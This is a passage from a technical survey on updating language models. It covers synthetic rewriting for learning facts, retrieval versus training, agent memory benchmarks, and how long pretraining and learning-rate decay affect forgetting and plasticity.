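In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) prevent the damage during the update instead of repairing it later. They generate the original assistant's answers to 9,600 general instructions once and save them. While the model learns new facts from short questions and answers, a KL penalty keeps its predictions on the saved answers close to the original's. They compared this method with others on three small assistants and two subjects. The table gives the average results in percentage points.

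| Method | New facts learned | Average drop on five general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.2 | 28.1 |
| LoRA | 5.1 | 13.7 |
| KL penalty on the new answers | 14.0 | 20.6 |
| Self-distillation | 8.5 | 14.2 |
| KL penalty on saved general answers | 15.5 | 2.4 |

Much of the drop under ordinary fine-tuning came from a change in style. The new answers were short, and the models' typical response to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. Scores barely changed on MMLU, where the researchers compared the probabilities of the options instead of having the model write an answer. Like Learning without Forgetting, the penalty in the third row does little to protect behaviour outside the new material.

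The self-distillation method in the table comes from *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), which proposed it as a way to learn from examples without losing earlier abilities. In Shi and colleagues' tests, it halved the damage but also nearly halved the learning. *Denser neq Better* reports that a related method learned new tasks faster but did not prevent forgetting. Training a model on its own text is therefore not enough, and the choice of teacher and prompts also matters.

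After an update on news, using the old assistant as the teacher could also make the model return to outdated answers, as in the example of Pennsylvania's governor. With the company's documents, the teacher had little chance to contradict what the model had just learned, because the original Qwen3-8B knew almost nothing about them and the chat prompts were unrelated to them.

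## Adding facts from a small set of documents: training or retrieval

Most of the updates described so far used about a billion tokens or more. A company that wants a model to use facts from its manuals may have only a thousandth as much text, with many of the facts stated only once. Training directly on so little text usually fails to teach the model those facts, so researchers first use a language model to expand it into a much larger body of text. The main alternative is retrieval, which leaves the weights unchanged and lets the system look up the documents.

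### Why a few mentions are not enough

Each training step on a sentence makes that exact sequence of tokens slightly more probable. After many repetitions, the model will memorize the wording, but it may still be unable to use the fact. For example, a model trained repeatedly on the handbook sentence "The head of the Lisbon office is Marta Reis" will complete "The head of the Lisbon office is" with the right name. But it may give a wrong answer when asked what job Marta Reis does. This failure, called the reversal curse, occurs because the model was only trained to predict the name from the job.

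Well-known facts don't have this problem because they appear on the web in so many different wordings. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) write in *Synthetic continued pretraining* that a model needs hundreds to thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn it. They add that a 13-year-old has learned from fewer than 100 million tokens, while the best open models trained on 15 trillion.

### Rewriting a small corpus around its entities

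Yang and colleagues tried to produce that variety artificially, starting with 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. In their method, EntiGraph, GPT-4 first reads a document and lists its entities, such as people, places and concepts. It then takes these entities two or three at a time and writes about how they are related in the document. The document stays in the prompt to discourage GPT-4 from making things up. EntiGraph produced 455 million tokens, 350 times the original amount. The team trained Llama 3 8B on this synthetic text twice, with some general web text as replay.

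The test had 4,609 four-option questions, which the model answered without seeing the documents. Training on the generated text raised its accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original documents instead left the model worse than before, even though the team had tuned the number of repetitions and the share of replay. Simple paraphrasing soon brought little further gain, so the team stopped it at 38 million tokens. With EntiGraph, each doubling of the generated text added roughly the same number of points. GPT-4, which wrote the training text, scored 51.3% without the documents, less than the small model did after training.

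Yang and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why rewriting helps even though it adds no new information. The model memorises only the links between entities that appear in its training text. Suppose the documents link A to B, B to C and C to D, which are 3 of the 12 possible one-way links among four entities. In each round, the rewriting method picks one of the 12 pairs at random. If the documents' links form a path from the first entity to the second, it writes out a link from the first to every entity along the path. Picking A and D therefore adds two new links, A to C and A to D, while picking D and A adds none.

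Two of the 12 possible picks teach A–C, and one each teaches A–D and B–D. The expected number of known links after t rounds is therefore

3 + [1 − (5/6)^t] + 2 · [1 − (11/12)^t]

which is 5.0 after 10 rounds and 5.6 after 20, and never exceeds 6. The accuracy of the real model followed a curve of this type. The limit of 6 represents everything that follows from the documents, so faithful rewriting can bring out what they imply but cannot go beyond it.

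### Letting the model decide how to study

EntiGraph uses the same kind of exercise for every document and relies on a stronger model to write it. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues at Meta (2025) let the model choose the exercises. The model first reads a document and proposes ways to study it, such as putting events on a timeline, linking a new fact to a familiar one or quizzing itself. It then applies each strategy to the document separately, and the results become training text. One version of the prompt asks for general strategies. A task-specific version describes the coming test and tells the model to imagine the test's questions before proposing strategies.

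The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4 billion words from each method. One test used 3,449 questions about obscure facts from Wikipedia, and the other, FinanceBench, used questions about company filings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Wikipedia facts | Company filings |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 10.5 |
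| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 17.6 |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3 | 26.8 |
| Active Reading, task-specific | 66.3 | 25.2 |
| No training, correct document in the prompt | 65.9 | 44.4 |

Giving the model information about the test made little difference, so the gains do not depend on training for particular questions. On Wikipedia facts, the trained model did as well without documents as the original model did when given the right one. But the original model made poor use of the documents, since a 70-billion-parameter assistant given the same ones scored 90.6%. On company filings, where many questions also require reasoning, training worked much less well than providing the document.

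Generated questions and answers contained the tested facts slightly more often than the Active Reading texts, but models learned the facts less well from them. Lin, Berges and colleagues think variety explains the difference, because the Active Reading texts about any one document shared fewer phrases. As the amount of text grew, paraphrasing stopped helping early and question writing levelled off later, while Active Reading was still improving at 4 billion words. That is more than a million words for every question in the Wikipedia test, although the documents contain many facts that the test does not cover.

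The method does not need a stronger model to generate the training texts. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 66.3% after training on its own texts and 62.3% after training on texts from a 70-billion-parameter model. Lin, Berges and colleagues suggest that a model may learn better from material close to its existing knowledge.

### Protecting old knowledge while adding more

In these first experiments, 10% of the training text was replayed general pretraining data. That was not enough for a larger collection, and accuracy on the original questions dropped sharply when the team added 4 or 16 times as many other Wikipedia articles.

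They then raised the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0003 and increased the share of pretraining data to match that of the added Wikipedia text. The higher rate alone damaged the model's existing knowledge, much as re-warming did in earlier experiments. More pretraining data repaired this damage, as measured on NaturalQuestions, a general question set. It also restored accuracy on the original questions, although their documents' share of the training text fell from 80% to 2.5% and the number of training steps on those documents stayed at 5,000.

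Loss of general ability does not fully explain the low scores in between. One of those weaker models, asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, answered "geoffrey hinton", who won it in a different year. It had learned to link the name with the award but not with the correct year. Lin, Berges and colleagues do not establish why pretraining data would help a model learn new facts. Their comparison also cannot isolate the effect of that data, because the runs with more of it were much longer (up to 200,000 steps, compared with about 6,000) and included more Wikipedia text.

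For the final model, WikiExpert, the researchers applied Active Reading to all 6 million Wikipedia articles. They trained the model on four passes through the resulting trillion tokens and a trillion tokens of pretraining data. Accuracy on SimpleQA, the full set of obscure questions, rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, above the 17.1% of a Llama model fifty times larger. Scores on two easier sets of factual questions rose by 2 and 4 points. All three tests measure factual knowledge, so they would not detect a loss of other skills, such as programming.

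This update used 8 trillion tokens, more than half as many as Llama 3 8B's original pretraining. The score was also far below the 66% that the same method achieved when the model had only a few thousand articles to learn, so it remains unclear how many facts a model can hold, even with more training.

### Keeping the documents outside the model

Retrieval avoids this training. The system cuts the documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When a question arrives, the system converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the closest lists and adds those passages to the model's context, the text it reads before answering.

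Retrieval suits changed facts particularly well. Once someone replaces the page on Pennsylvania's governor, the next answer can use the new name, and no new training data has to outweigh years of older text. Restoring the page reverses the change. A user can also check the passage behind an answer, whereas no one can point to the place in the weights where a fact came from. Since the weights stay the same, updating the documents cannot make the model forget what it learned in training.

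The drawback of retrieval is that the system has to search and read again for every question. Lin, Berges and colleagues list the extra storage, memory, computing and delay, and Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues, in *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, give the resources that long contexts require as one reason to keep updating weights. By a rough calculation, training takes less computing than retrieval after about 680,000 questions, assuming that retrieved passages add 4,000 tokens to each question, training takes about three times as much computing per token as reading, and the model trains on the EntiGraph text twice. This estimate leaves out the replay text and the cost of having GPT-4 write the training text.

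Search also works poorly when the answer depends on a connection that the question does not mention, because it looks for passages that resemble the question. After training on the EntiGraph text and then on instructions, Yang and colleagues' model could compare one journalist's views on American dentistry and on the film *Fight Club* without either article in the prompt. A model that relies on retrieval has no access to the new facts when the search fails or nobody runs one.

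### Training and retrieval on the same questions

Yang and colleagues also tested the original and EntiGraph-trained models with a retrieval system, using the same questions about the 265 documents.

| Model and method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on EntiGraph text | 56.2% |
| Llama 3 8B with retrieval | 60.4% |
| Trained model with retrieval | 62.6% |
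| GPT-4 with the whole document | 86.1% |

Training alone gave 80% of the improvement that retrieval gave, and combining the two worked best. But training added only 2.2 points on top of retrieval, a small gain for 455 million generated tokens. The right document was among the retrieved passages for 99.6% of questions, so nearly all the remaining errors came from poor reading or reasoning. Using a stronger model to read the passages would help far more than training the weaker one on the documents, as GPT-4's score shows.

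Each question names the article and its author, which makes the search unusually easy and so favours retrieval in this comparison. Training might add more where users ask vague questions and the search often fails, but this experiment did not test that. For a small collection that people consult by name, retrieval is the better first choice.

### Memory that an agent writes itself

Retrieval can also draw on the model's own experience. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks over many steps, for example by running commands. After each task, it can save a record or lesson in an external memory and look it up later. The weights never change, but Hu, Long and Wang (2026) argue in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* that the conflict between stability and plasticity reappears in retrieval, because old and new memories compete for limited space in the context.

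The test used ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent controls through text. The agent first practised 200 tasks of the form "put X in Y", then 200 of the form "put a clean X in Y". One version of the agent saved full records of its actions, and the other saved only general lessons. The table shows how often each version succeeded at the second kind of task.

| What the agent saved | Practised only the second task | Practised both tasks |
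|---|---|---|
| Full records | 80.5% | 71.0% |
| General lessons | 65.5% | 72.0% |

Without memory, the agent succeeded 54% of the time, so every version of memory was useful. But full records of the first task lowered its success on the second by 9.5 points. Those records described taking an object and putting it down, but left out the cleaning. Most of the harm was on tasks that the agent could not do without memory, where success dropped by 26 points. General lessons carried over better, though the two versions ended up with nearly equal scores. Full records worked better for an agent with only one kind of task. The pattern was similar in BabyAI, a second simulated environment. Each test set had only 100 tasks, so differences of a few points mean little.

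Sorting the memory can reduce this interference. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) grouped lessons on code repair by task type and retrieved them only for tasks of the same type. Average performance was 0.816, compared with 0.713 when the same lessons were kept in a single shared memory.

Whether memory appears to work also depends on how the tasks are related. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) used sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks designed so that earlier solutions, evidence or procedures could be reused later, and compared them with ordinary sequences that didn't guarantee this. On the designed sequences, memory systems differed clearly in how well they helped an agent learn. On the ordinary sequences and on held-out tasks, gains were often small and memory sometimes made the agent worse, even though the paper's own memory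 system filtered out unreliable experiences before saving them. Good results on related tasks are therefore weak evidence that memory will help an agent whose tasks may be unrelated.

### How much agents gain from experience

A strong model can do well on a long series of tasks without learning anything along the way. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, correct for this by running each system twice, once with its memory intact and once with a reset before every task. They then calculate

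normalised gain = (reward with memory − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

using average rewards. If an agent's average reward is 0.40 with resets and 0.55 with memory, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. Memory has given it a quarter of the improvement that was possible.

The benchmark has six series of 12 to 120 tasks each, in areas such as software, sales forecasting and poker. Each series contains a hidden pattern that an agent could not know in advance but could discover. In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure column names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars, and it earns a higher reward for using fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so the agent has to work out which of its notes still apply.

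The table compares ways of keeping experience. The simplest method leaves the whole history in the context. In the notepad method, the model writes and revises its own notes. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, while ACE maintains a set of lessons that it updates after each task. The coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, keep one conversation and compress it as it grows.

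| Model | Whole history | Notepad | Mem0 | ACE | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | not tested | not tested | 23.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | 20.2% | 8.6% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Elaborate memory brought no reliable advantage over simply keeping the history in these tests, even at a much higher price. ACE cost about $63 for a full run, more than three times as much as keeping the history with the same model. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history outperforms dedicated memory systems, but that is too strong, because Mem0 did equally well with GPT-5.4 and the notepad did slightly better with Gemini. The leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* gives somewhat different figures for the same systems, with Mem0 at 22.4% and the whole history at 18.9%. Keeping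 everything works only while the history fits in the context, and these series are short compared with months of work.

*SCLATE* (2026) found a similar pattern in tests of ten models across 30 simulated working days. Every form of memory scored better than no memory, but adding a separate memory system to an agent's built-in one lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

Agents in Asawa and colleagues' tests often held on to early mistakes even after feedback that they were wrong. Others overreacted to the latest result. In a talk published by Snorkel AI (2026) as *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa described an agent that forecast sales too high, then too low, and then returned to its first forecast instead of trying something in between. Another agent, working on medical studies, dismissed useful data as belonging to a study format that did not exist. Asawa suggested that written memory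 can make such errors harder to fix, because a model may rely too heavily on its own earlier notes.

To separate the two kinds of failure, the team measured gain on the first task after each change in conditions, when only older knowledge could help, and gain on the tasks that followed. Sonnet with a notepad kept the most useful knowledge across changes but adapted less well afterwards. Sonnet with its whole history and Claude Code adapted fastest. GPT-5.4 with its whole history carried over almost nothing between conditions, although its weights had not changed.

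The 12 systems on the leaderboard all use models at least a generation old, and newer models may handle their notes better. None of the systems updates its weights, so the benchmark does not show whether training would do better than memory. Asawa expects that training eventually will, but questions whether a model is still plastic enough to keep learning after today's long pretraining.

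## Whether longer pretraining makes a model harder to change

Long pretraining could make a model harder to update in two ways. It might make old knowledge more fragile, so that the same change to the weights destroys more of it, a problem called catastrophic overtraining. It might also make the model slower to learn anything new, which is called loss of plasticity. Researchers have found both in small language models, but it is unclear how much they affect large ones. The way pretraining ends may also matter as much as its length.

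### A better base model that fine-tunes worse

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied the first problem using intermediate pretraining checkpoints that developers had released. The OLMo-1B checkpoints had been trained on between 40 billion and 3 trillion tokens. The researchers gave each checkpoint the same instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning. They tried seven learning rates per checkpoint and kept the one that produced the best answers.

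The base model improved throughout pretraining, but the tuned versions did not. After tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of 180,000 instructions and responses, the 3-trillion-token model did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the checkpoint from 2.3 trillion tokens. It also did about 2% worse on general tests such as ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, it fell to the level of the checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens, which had half as much pretraining.

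The team also trained the checkpoints to handle images. Scores on image tests kept rising with longer pretraining, but the later checkpoints lost more of their language abilities. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, they ended up scoring lower than earlier ones.

The decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter. It did not appear in the 7-billion-parameter model, which the team tested up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, so the larger model may not have trained for long enough to show the decline. If the decline depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters, it would begin at around 17.5 trillion tokens in the larger model.

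*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) gives some support from a different test. It fine-tuned OLMo checkpoints on school mathematics and slightly disturbed the weights during fine-tuning. Longer pretraining could make the outcome less stable, so that a small disturbance changed the final model more.

### Removing the difference in learning rate

Later checkpoints from a single run have trained on more text, but they have also trained at a lower learning rate, and either difference could explain their worse results.

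Springer and colleagues therefore trained a separate model for each budget of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 billion tokens of web text. The models had 15, 30 or 90 million parameters, and each run had its own cosine schedule that ended at a learning rate of zero. The 30-million-parameter model with the largest budget trained on about 4,300 tokens per parameter, more than twice the ratio of Llama 3 8B.

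The first test added random noise to the finished weights:

new weights = old weights + ε, with ε ~ N(0, γ²·Σ)

Here ε is a list of random numbers, one per weight, with an average of zero. Σ gives the numbers in each layer the same spread as that layer's initial random weights, and γ scales them all. For a given γ, the size of the noise doesn't depend on how long the model has trained.

The same noise raised perplexity on web text more in models with longer pretraining, which Springer and colleagues call progressive sensitivity. Longer pretraining also lowers the perplexity a model starts from, so perplexity after the noise is higher only if the extra increase is larger than that initial reduction.

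| Pretraining | Perplexity before noise | Rise caused by noise | Perplexity after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 30 | 2 | 32 |
| Medium | 25 | 4 | 29 |
| Long | 23 | 9 | 32 |

From short to medium pretraining, the base model improves by 5 and the damage from noise grows by only 2. From medium to long, the base model improves by 2 but the damage grows by 5. The last column therefore falls and then rises. With stronger noise, the rise begins at a smaller token budget.

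Fine-tuning also made longer-trained models lose more of their old ability, and at high learning rates the curves became U-shaped. The learning rate was a rough measure of the size of the change because, at a fixed rate, the weights moved about equally far in all the models.

A developer would normally lower the learning rate for a fragile model, but a rate low enough to protect old knowledge may be too low for the new task. The team therefore also tested the 30-million-parameter model using the best rate for each new task. With enough pretraining, its old-text perplexity eventually got worse on four of the six datasets shown, including mathematics and code, and its performance on the new task got worse on two. On SIQA, a set of questions about social situations, neither measure got worse. Progressive sensitivity therefore doesn't always lead to a worse model once the developer has tuned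 the learning rate.

### Why knowledge learned late costs more than it brings

Springer and colleagues also analysed a network simple enough to solve with equations. The network multiplies its input by two matrices in turn and has to learn a fixed linear rule. The rule consists of separate features of different strengths, which the network learns one at a time, strongest first.

Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². It also gives noise something new to damage. The network stores the feature in both matrices, so an error in either one distorts it. For a network of width d and noise of size γ, the expected damage grows by 2dγ²·σ. The net change in the noisy network's loss is therefore about

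2dγ²·σ − σ² = (2dγ² − σ)·σ

Suppose 2dγ² is 0.5. A strong feature with σ = 2 lowers the loss by 4 and adds 1 of damage, for a net improvement of 3. A weak feature with σ = 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.09 and adds 0.15 of damage, so learning it raises the noisy network's loss by 0.06. Weak features can do net harm because the benefit is proportional to the square of the strength, while the damage is proportional to the strength itself. The network learns these weak features last.

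Fine-tuning has a similar effect when the new task needs the same features at different strengths. Suppose a feature should have strength 1 for pretraining and 3 for the new task. If pretraining stopped before the network learned the feature, its strength stays at 0, which adds 1 to the pretraining loss both before and after fine-tuning. If the network did learn the feature, fine-tuning moves its strength from 1 to 3 and raises that loss from 0 to 4. A penalty on moving away from the pretrained network could stop the feature at 2, which limits the loss to 1 but leaves the new task half learned.

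This argument doesn't involve learning rate decay, so in principle longer training is enough to cause the effect. But it assumes that the new task relies on some features much more strongly than pretraining did, and that the model is linear, which language models are not.

### Networks that stop learning

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, studied the other problem, which is that a network can become worse at learning new tasks. They trained an image classifier on thousands of short tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, then stop signs and school buses, and had 1,200 training images. The tasks did not get harder, so a falling score from task to task meant that the network was getting worse at learning.

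On early tasks, it classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, it did little better than a linear classifier, and at some learning rates it did worse.

In a second experiment, the team added five image classes at a time and kept training on all the earlier ones, so forgetting could not explain a decline. After 40 classes, the network's accuracy began to fall below that of a network retrained from scratch on the same images, and at 100 classes it was 5% lower.

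Many units in these networks had become dormant, meaning they hardly ever responded to any input, and others had become too alike to be useful. The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, resets the least-used units to new random values. In a layer of 512 units, it replaced about one every 200 updates. A new unit's output weights start at zero, so the reset doesn't disturb what the network already does. Continual backpropagation preserved the ability to learn in both experiments. Penalising large weights also helped in many cases.

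So Dohare and colleagues' networks could no longer make useful changes, whereas the changes in Springer and colleagues' models did more damage. In the linear theory, longer pretraining helps with the new task. The network that never learned the feature can't acquire it during fine-tuning and keeps an error of 3² = 9, while the longer-trained network gets it right. The image-trained versions of OLMo-1B fit this pattern, as longer pretraining led them to learn the new task better and forget more. The two problems overlap when longer pretraining also hurts the new task, as it did for instruction following in OLMo-1B.

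Researchers disagree about how catastrophic overtraining relates to loss of plasticity. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) treat them as the same phenomenon. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue nearly the opposite, that overtrained models are more plastic and therefore learn new features and lose old ones more quickly. The results with images are a good reason to measure learning and forgetting separately, because a single score after fine-tuning mixes them.

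### Loss of plasticity in language models

Dohare and colleagues note that plasticity loss may not occur over a small number of tasks, and most language models go through only a few stages of training. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, at the AI company Zyphra, therefore used a much longer sequence. They trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the token tables, on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens for each language. They repeated this cycle with fresh samples, for up to 48 cycles in total.

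After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and then discarded it. They plotted the copy's loss during this training and measured the area under the curve, which is smaller when a model learns faster. They reported the change since the first cycle:

change = 100 · (area after cycle k / area after cycle 1 − 1)

The models with 5 and 12 million parameters got worse at learning Vietnamese straight after the first cycle. Larger models improved for a while, presumably because the other languages helped, and then began to get worse. The 83-million-parameter model began to get worse after the seventh cycle, at 280 billion tokens, or about 3,400 per parameter. The changes were small, and even the largest model improved by only a little over 1.5%.

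Plasticity loss began later in larger models, but doubling the model size less than doubled the number of tokens before it began. If that pattern continues, a large model would begin to lose plasticity at fewer tokens per parameter than a small one. The decline also appeared when the languages were mixed throughout training, so it does not depend on abrupt changes of data. The team found growing weights and dormant units, as in the image networks, but could not identify a single cause.

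These runs kept the learning rate constant after each warm-up, so a model can become slower at learning even without learning-rate decay. Decay could still explain why old knowledge becomes fragile.

### Whether the final decay is the cause

Rofin and colleagues argue that learning rate decay drives catastrophic overtraining by making models sharper. Sharpness is how steeply the loss curves upwards around a model's weights. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give the connection with forgetting:

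rise in old loss ≈ ½ · (distance moved)² · (curvature in that direction)

If the curvature doubles, the same change does twice as much harm, and a developer would have to make the change about 30% smaller to compensate. The formula is reliable only for small changes. For large ones, Springer and colleagues found more harm than it predicts, while Watts and colleagues usually found less when they fine-tuned on code.

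A one-weight example shows how the learning rate limits sharpness. If the loss is ½·h·w², where h is the curvature, its gradient is h·w, and a training step at learning rate η moves the weight from w to

w − η·h·w = (1 − η·h)·w

When h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side, so the weight cannot settle there. Lowering the learning rate η raises this limit and lets the model settle in narrower valleys. Language models are trained with more complicated methods, so the exact limit may not apply to them.

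Rofin and colleagues estimated the sharpness of checkpoints from five open models by adding noise to the weights and measuring the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. Two of the models, SmolLM3 and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, had kept a constant learning rate for most of pretraining. Their sharpness stayed flat during that phase and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. When the team fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints at a fixed learning rate, forgetting jumped at the same point in pretraining. SmolLM3 trained on 11.2 trillion tokens in total, so this is strong evidence that a model can train on a great deal of text at a constant learning rate without becoming more fragile.

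Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. Developers often switch to more selective data when the decay begins, so the change in data could also explain the results. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training models on the same text with different schedules. The table compares a constant rate with the best decaying schedule on each measure.

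| Model | Pretraining loss | Base model's test average | Average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens plus mid-training | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

The models pretrained at a constant learning rate were worse base models but better after fine-tuning, even though the team searched for the best fine-tuning rate for every model. In the 1-billion-parameter models they examined, decaying the learning rate made the loss two to three times sharper. The gains are only about a point, but they show that the schedule matters when the amount of text is fixed. The results leave open whether more text would do harm at a constant rate.

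*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) comes closer to testing that. Quantization rounds a model's weights to save memory, which changes them slightly. In models trained on 10 to 100 billion tokens, the resulting error rose slightly while the learning rate was constant, then jumped when the learning rate decayed. It reached about the same level regardless of the token count.

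Watts and colleagues, including some of the original study's team, found that the number of pretraining tokens did matter. In models with 20 to 150 million parameters and cosine schedules, forgetting grew with longer pretraining, as in that study. Even when learning-rate decay was limited to the last tenth of training, the 60-million-parameter models trained on the most tokens degraded most when quantized.

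The length of the learning-rate decay may account for part of this disagreement. In Springer and colleagues' controlled runs, every model ended at a learning rate of zero, but the decay took up 90% of each run, so a model trained on 32 times as many tokens also spent 32 times as many steps at falling rates. The final learning rate therefore cannot explain their results, but the length of the decay could. Watts and colleagues found that shortening the decay from 20% to 5% of training reduced forgetting, although it made the base model worse. Separating the effect of token count from that of decay length would require models with different token counts and equally long decays, all fine-tuned in the same way.

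Learning-rate decay is probably the larger cause in models that use a short decay at the end of training. Under a cosine schedule, training on more text also lengthens the decay, so the practical result is the same whichever is the cause. Limited capacity is another possible explanation.

### Making a model less fragile

A developer who controls pretraining can aim for a flatter solution, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. Watts and colleagues did this with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. They pretrained a 60-million-parameter model on 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned it on code. For the same loss on the code, the loss on the old text rose by 0.1 with SAM and 0.5 without it.

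SAM roughly doubles the compute needed for each step, but using it in place of the ordinary method only during the learning-rate decay keeps much of the benefit. Watts and colleagues took OLMo 2 1B after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and used SAM for 50 billion tokens of mid-training. The resulting base model had an average score of 42.9, compared with 43.2 for the ordinary method. SAM reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on one mathematics dataset, 22% on another and 35% on instructions, but did not reduce it after fine-tuning on text about music.

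Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, can help a model learn new tasks after pretraining. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied its strength in models with up to 4 billion parameters. For an OLMo 2 model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the usual strength of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. This agrees with Dohare and colleagues' finding that small weights help preserve plasticity. Han and colleagues measured how well the models learned new tasks, but not how much they forgot.

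Someone who has only the finished model can still change how fine-tuning begins. For models fine-tuned to the same training loss, Rofin and colleagues found that lower learning rates preserved more general ability, so they recommend the lowest rate that still learns the task well. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, start with the old training objective and phase in the new one:

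loss = (1 − a) · pretraining loss + a · fine-tuning loss

The share a rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a set number of steps, so the method amounts to replay that fades out. On the OLMo-1B checkpoints, it reduced the harm from longer pretraining. The harm therefore depends partly on how training shifts to the new task, not only on the checkpoint.

### Larger models and continued pretraining

None of these studies fine-tuned a model with more than 8 billion parameters. Yano and colleagues found that avoiding decay helped the 8-billion-parameter model more than the smaller one, which suggests that the effect of decay does not fade up to that size. But they compared only two sizes, and fine-tuned performance has still not been seen to decline with more tokens in a 7-billion-parameter model.

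Even in small models, the effect is a weak argument for short pretraining. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) found that models trained far beyond the Chinchilla ratio still did better after fine-tuning than models trained at that ratio, although the best number of tokens per parameter was somewhat lower for fine-tuned models than for base models.

Continued pretraining usually involves more text than fine-tuning and moves the weights further, which could hurt, but the new text resembles the old and often includes replay, which could help. Re-warming the learning rate may also move the model out of the narrow valley where pretraining ended. That would help explain why Gupta and colleagues saw the loss rise when they re-warmed a model on its original data.

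There is little direct evidence that long pretraining harms such updates. Gupta and colleagues found that Pythia 410M did not learn new text any better when they started from an earlier checkpoint. But Pythia 410M had been trained on only about 730 tokens per parameter, far below the ratio at which OLMo-1B began to decline. The results from the six open models that Öncel and colleagues updated don't settle the question either.

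*Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* gives a formula for the loss during an update in which the change of data does the same harm whichever checkpoint the update starts from. Progressive sensitivity implies instead that later checkpoints should suffer more. In the formula, the starting checkpoint matters through its "loss potential", the final learning rate of pretraining divided by its peak. A model decayed to a tenth of its peak rate has a loss potential of 0.1, and one saved before the decay has a potential of 1. Yano and colleagues report that the paper found that models with a higher potential reached a lower loss on the new text, and that it recommended releasing such versions for others to update. This agrees with DeepSeek's choice to start its code update from a checkpoint saved before the decay.

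## Limited capacity, and replay text that the model writes itself

A small model trained on a lot of text may forget old knowledge when it learns something new because it has no spare capacity. To test this, researchers have to rule out a more common cause of forgetting, which is that nothing in the new training data protects the old knowledge. Replaying the original training text would protect it, but most developers of open-weight models keep that text private. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) instead used text generated by the model itself. This prevented nearly all forgetting in models with spare capacity, but not in models close to full.

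### Sampling old text from the model

A base model learns to give each possible next token roughly the probability it had in the training text. If a program draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, the result resembles the training data in subject and style. Marek and colleagues freeze a copy of the model before an update and sample replay text from it. They then train the model on

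loss = loss on new data + λ · replay loss

where λ sets the strength of the protection. They tried two kinds of replay loss. One is the ordinary next-token loss on the replay text, and the other is the KL divergence between the frozen copy's predictions and the updated model's.

On text sampled from the frozen copy, both losses have the same goal. The divergence is

KL(old ‖ new) = average of [ln P_old(text) − ln P_new(text)]

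where the average runs over texts sampled from the old model. The old model is frozen, so training cannot change the first term. Only the average of −ln P_new(text) is left to minimise, and that is the next-token loss on the old model's own text.

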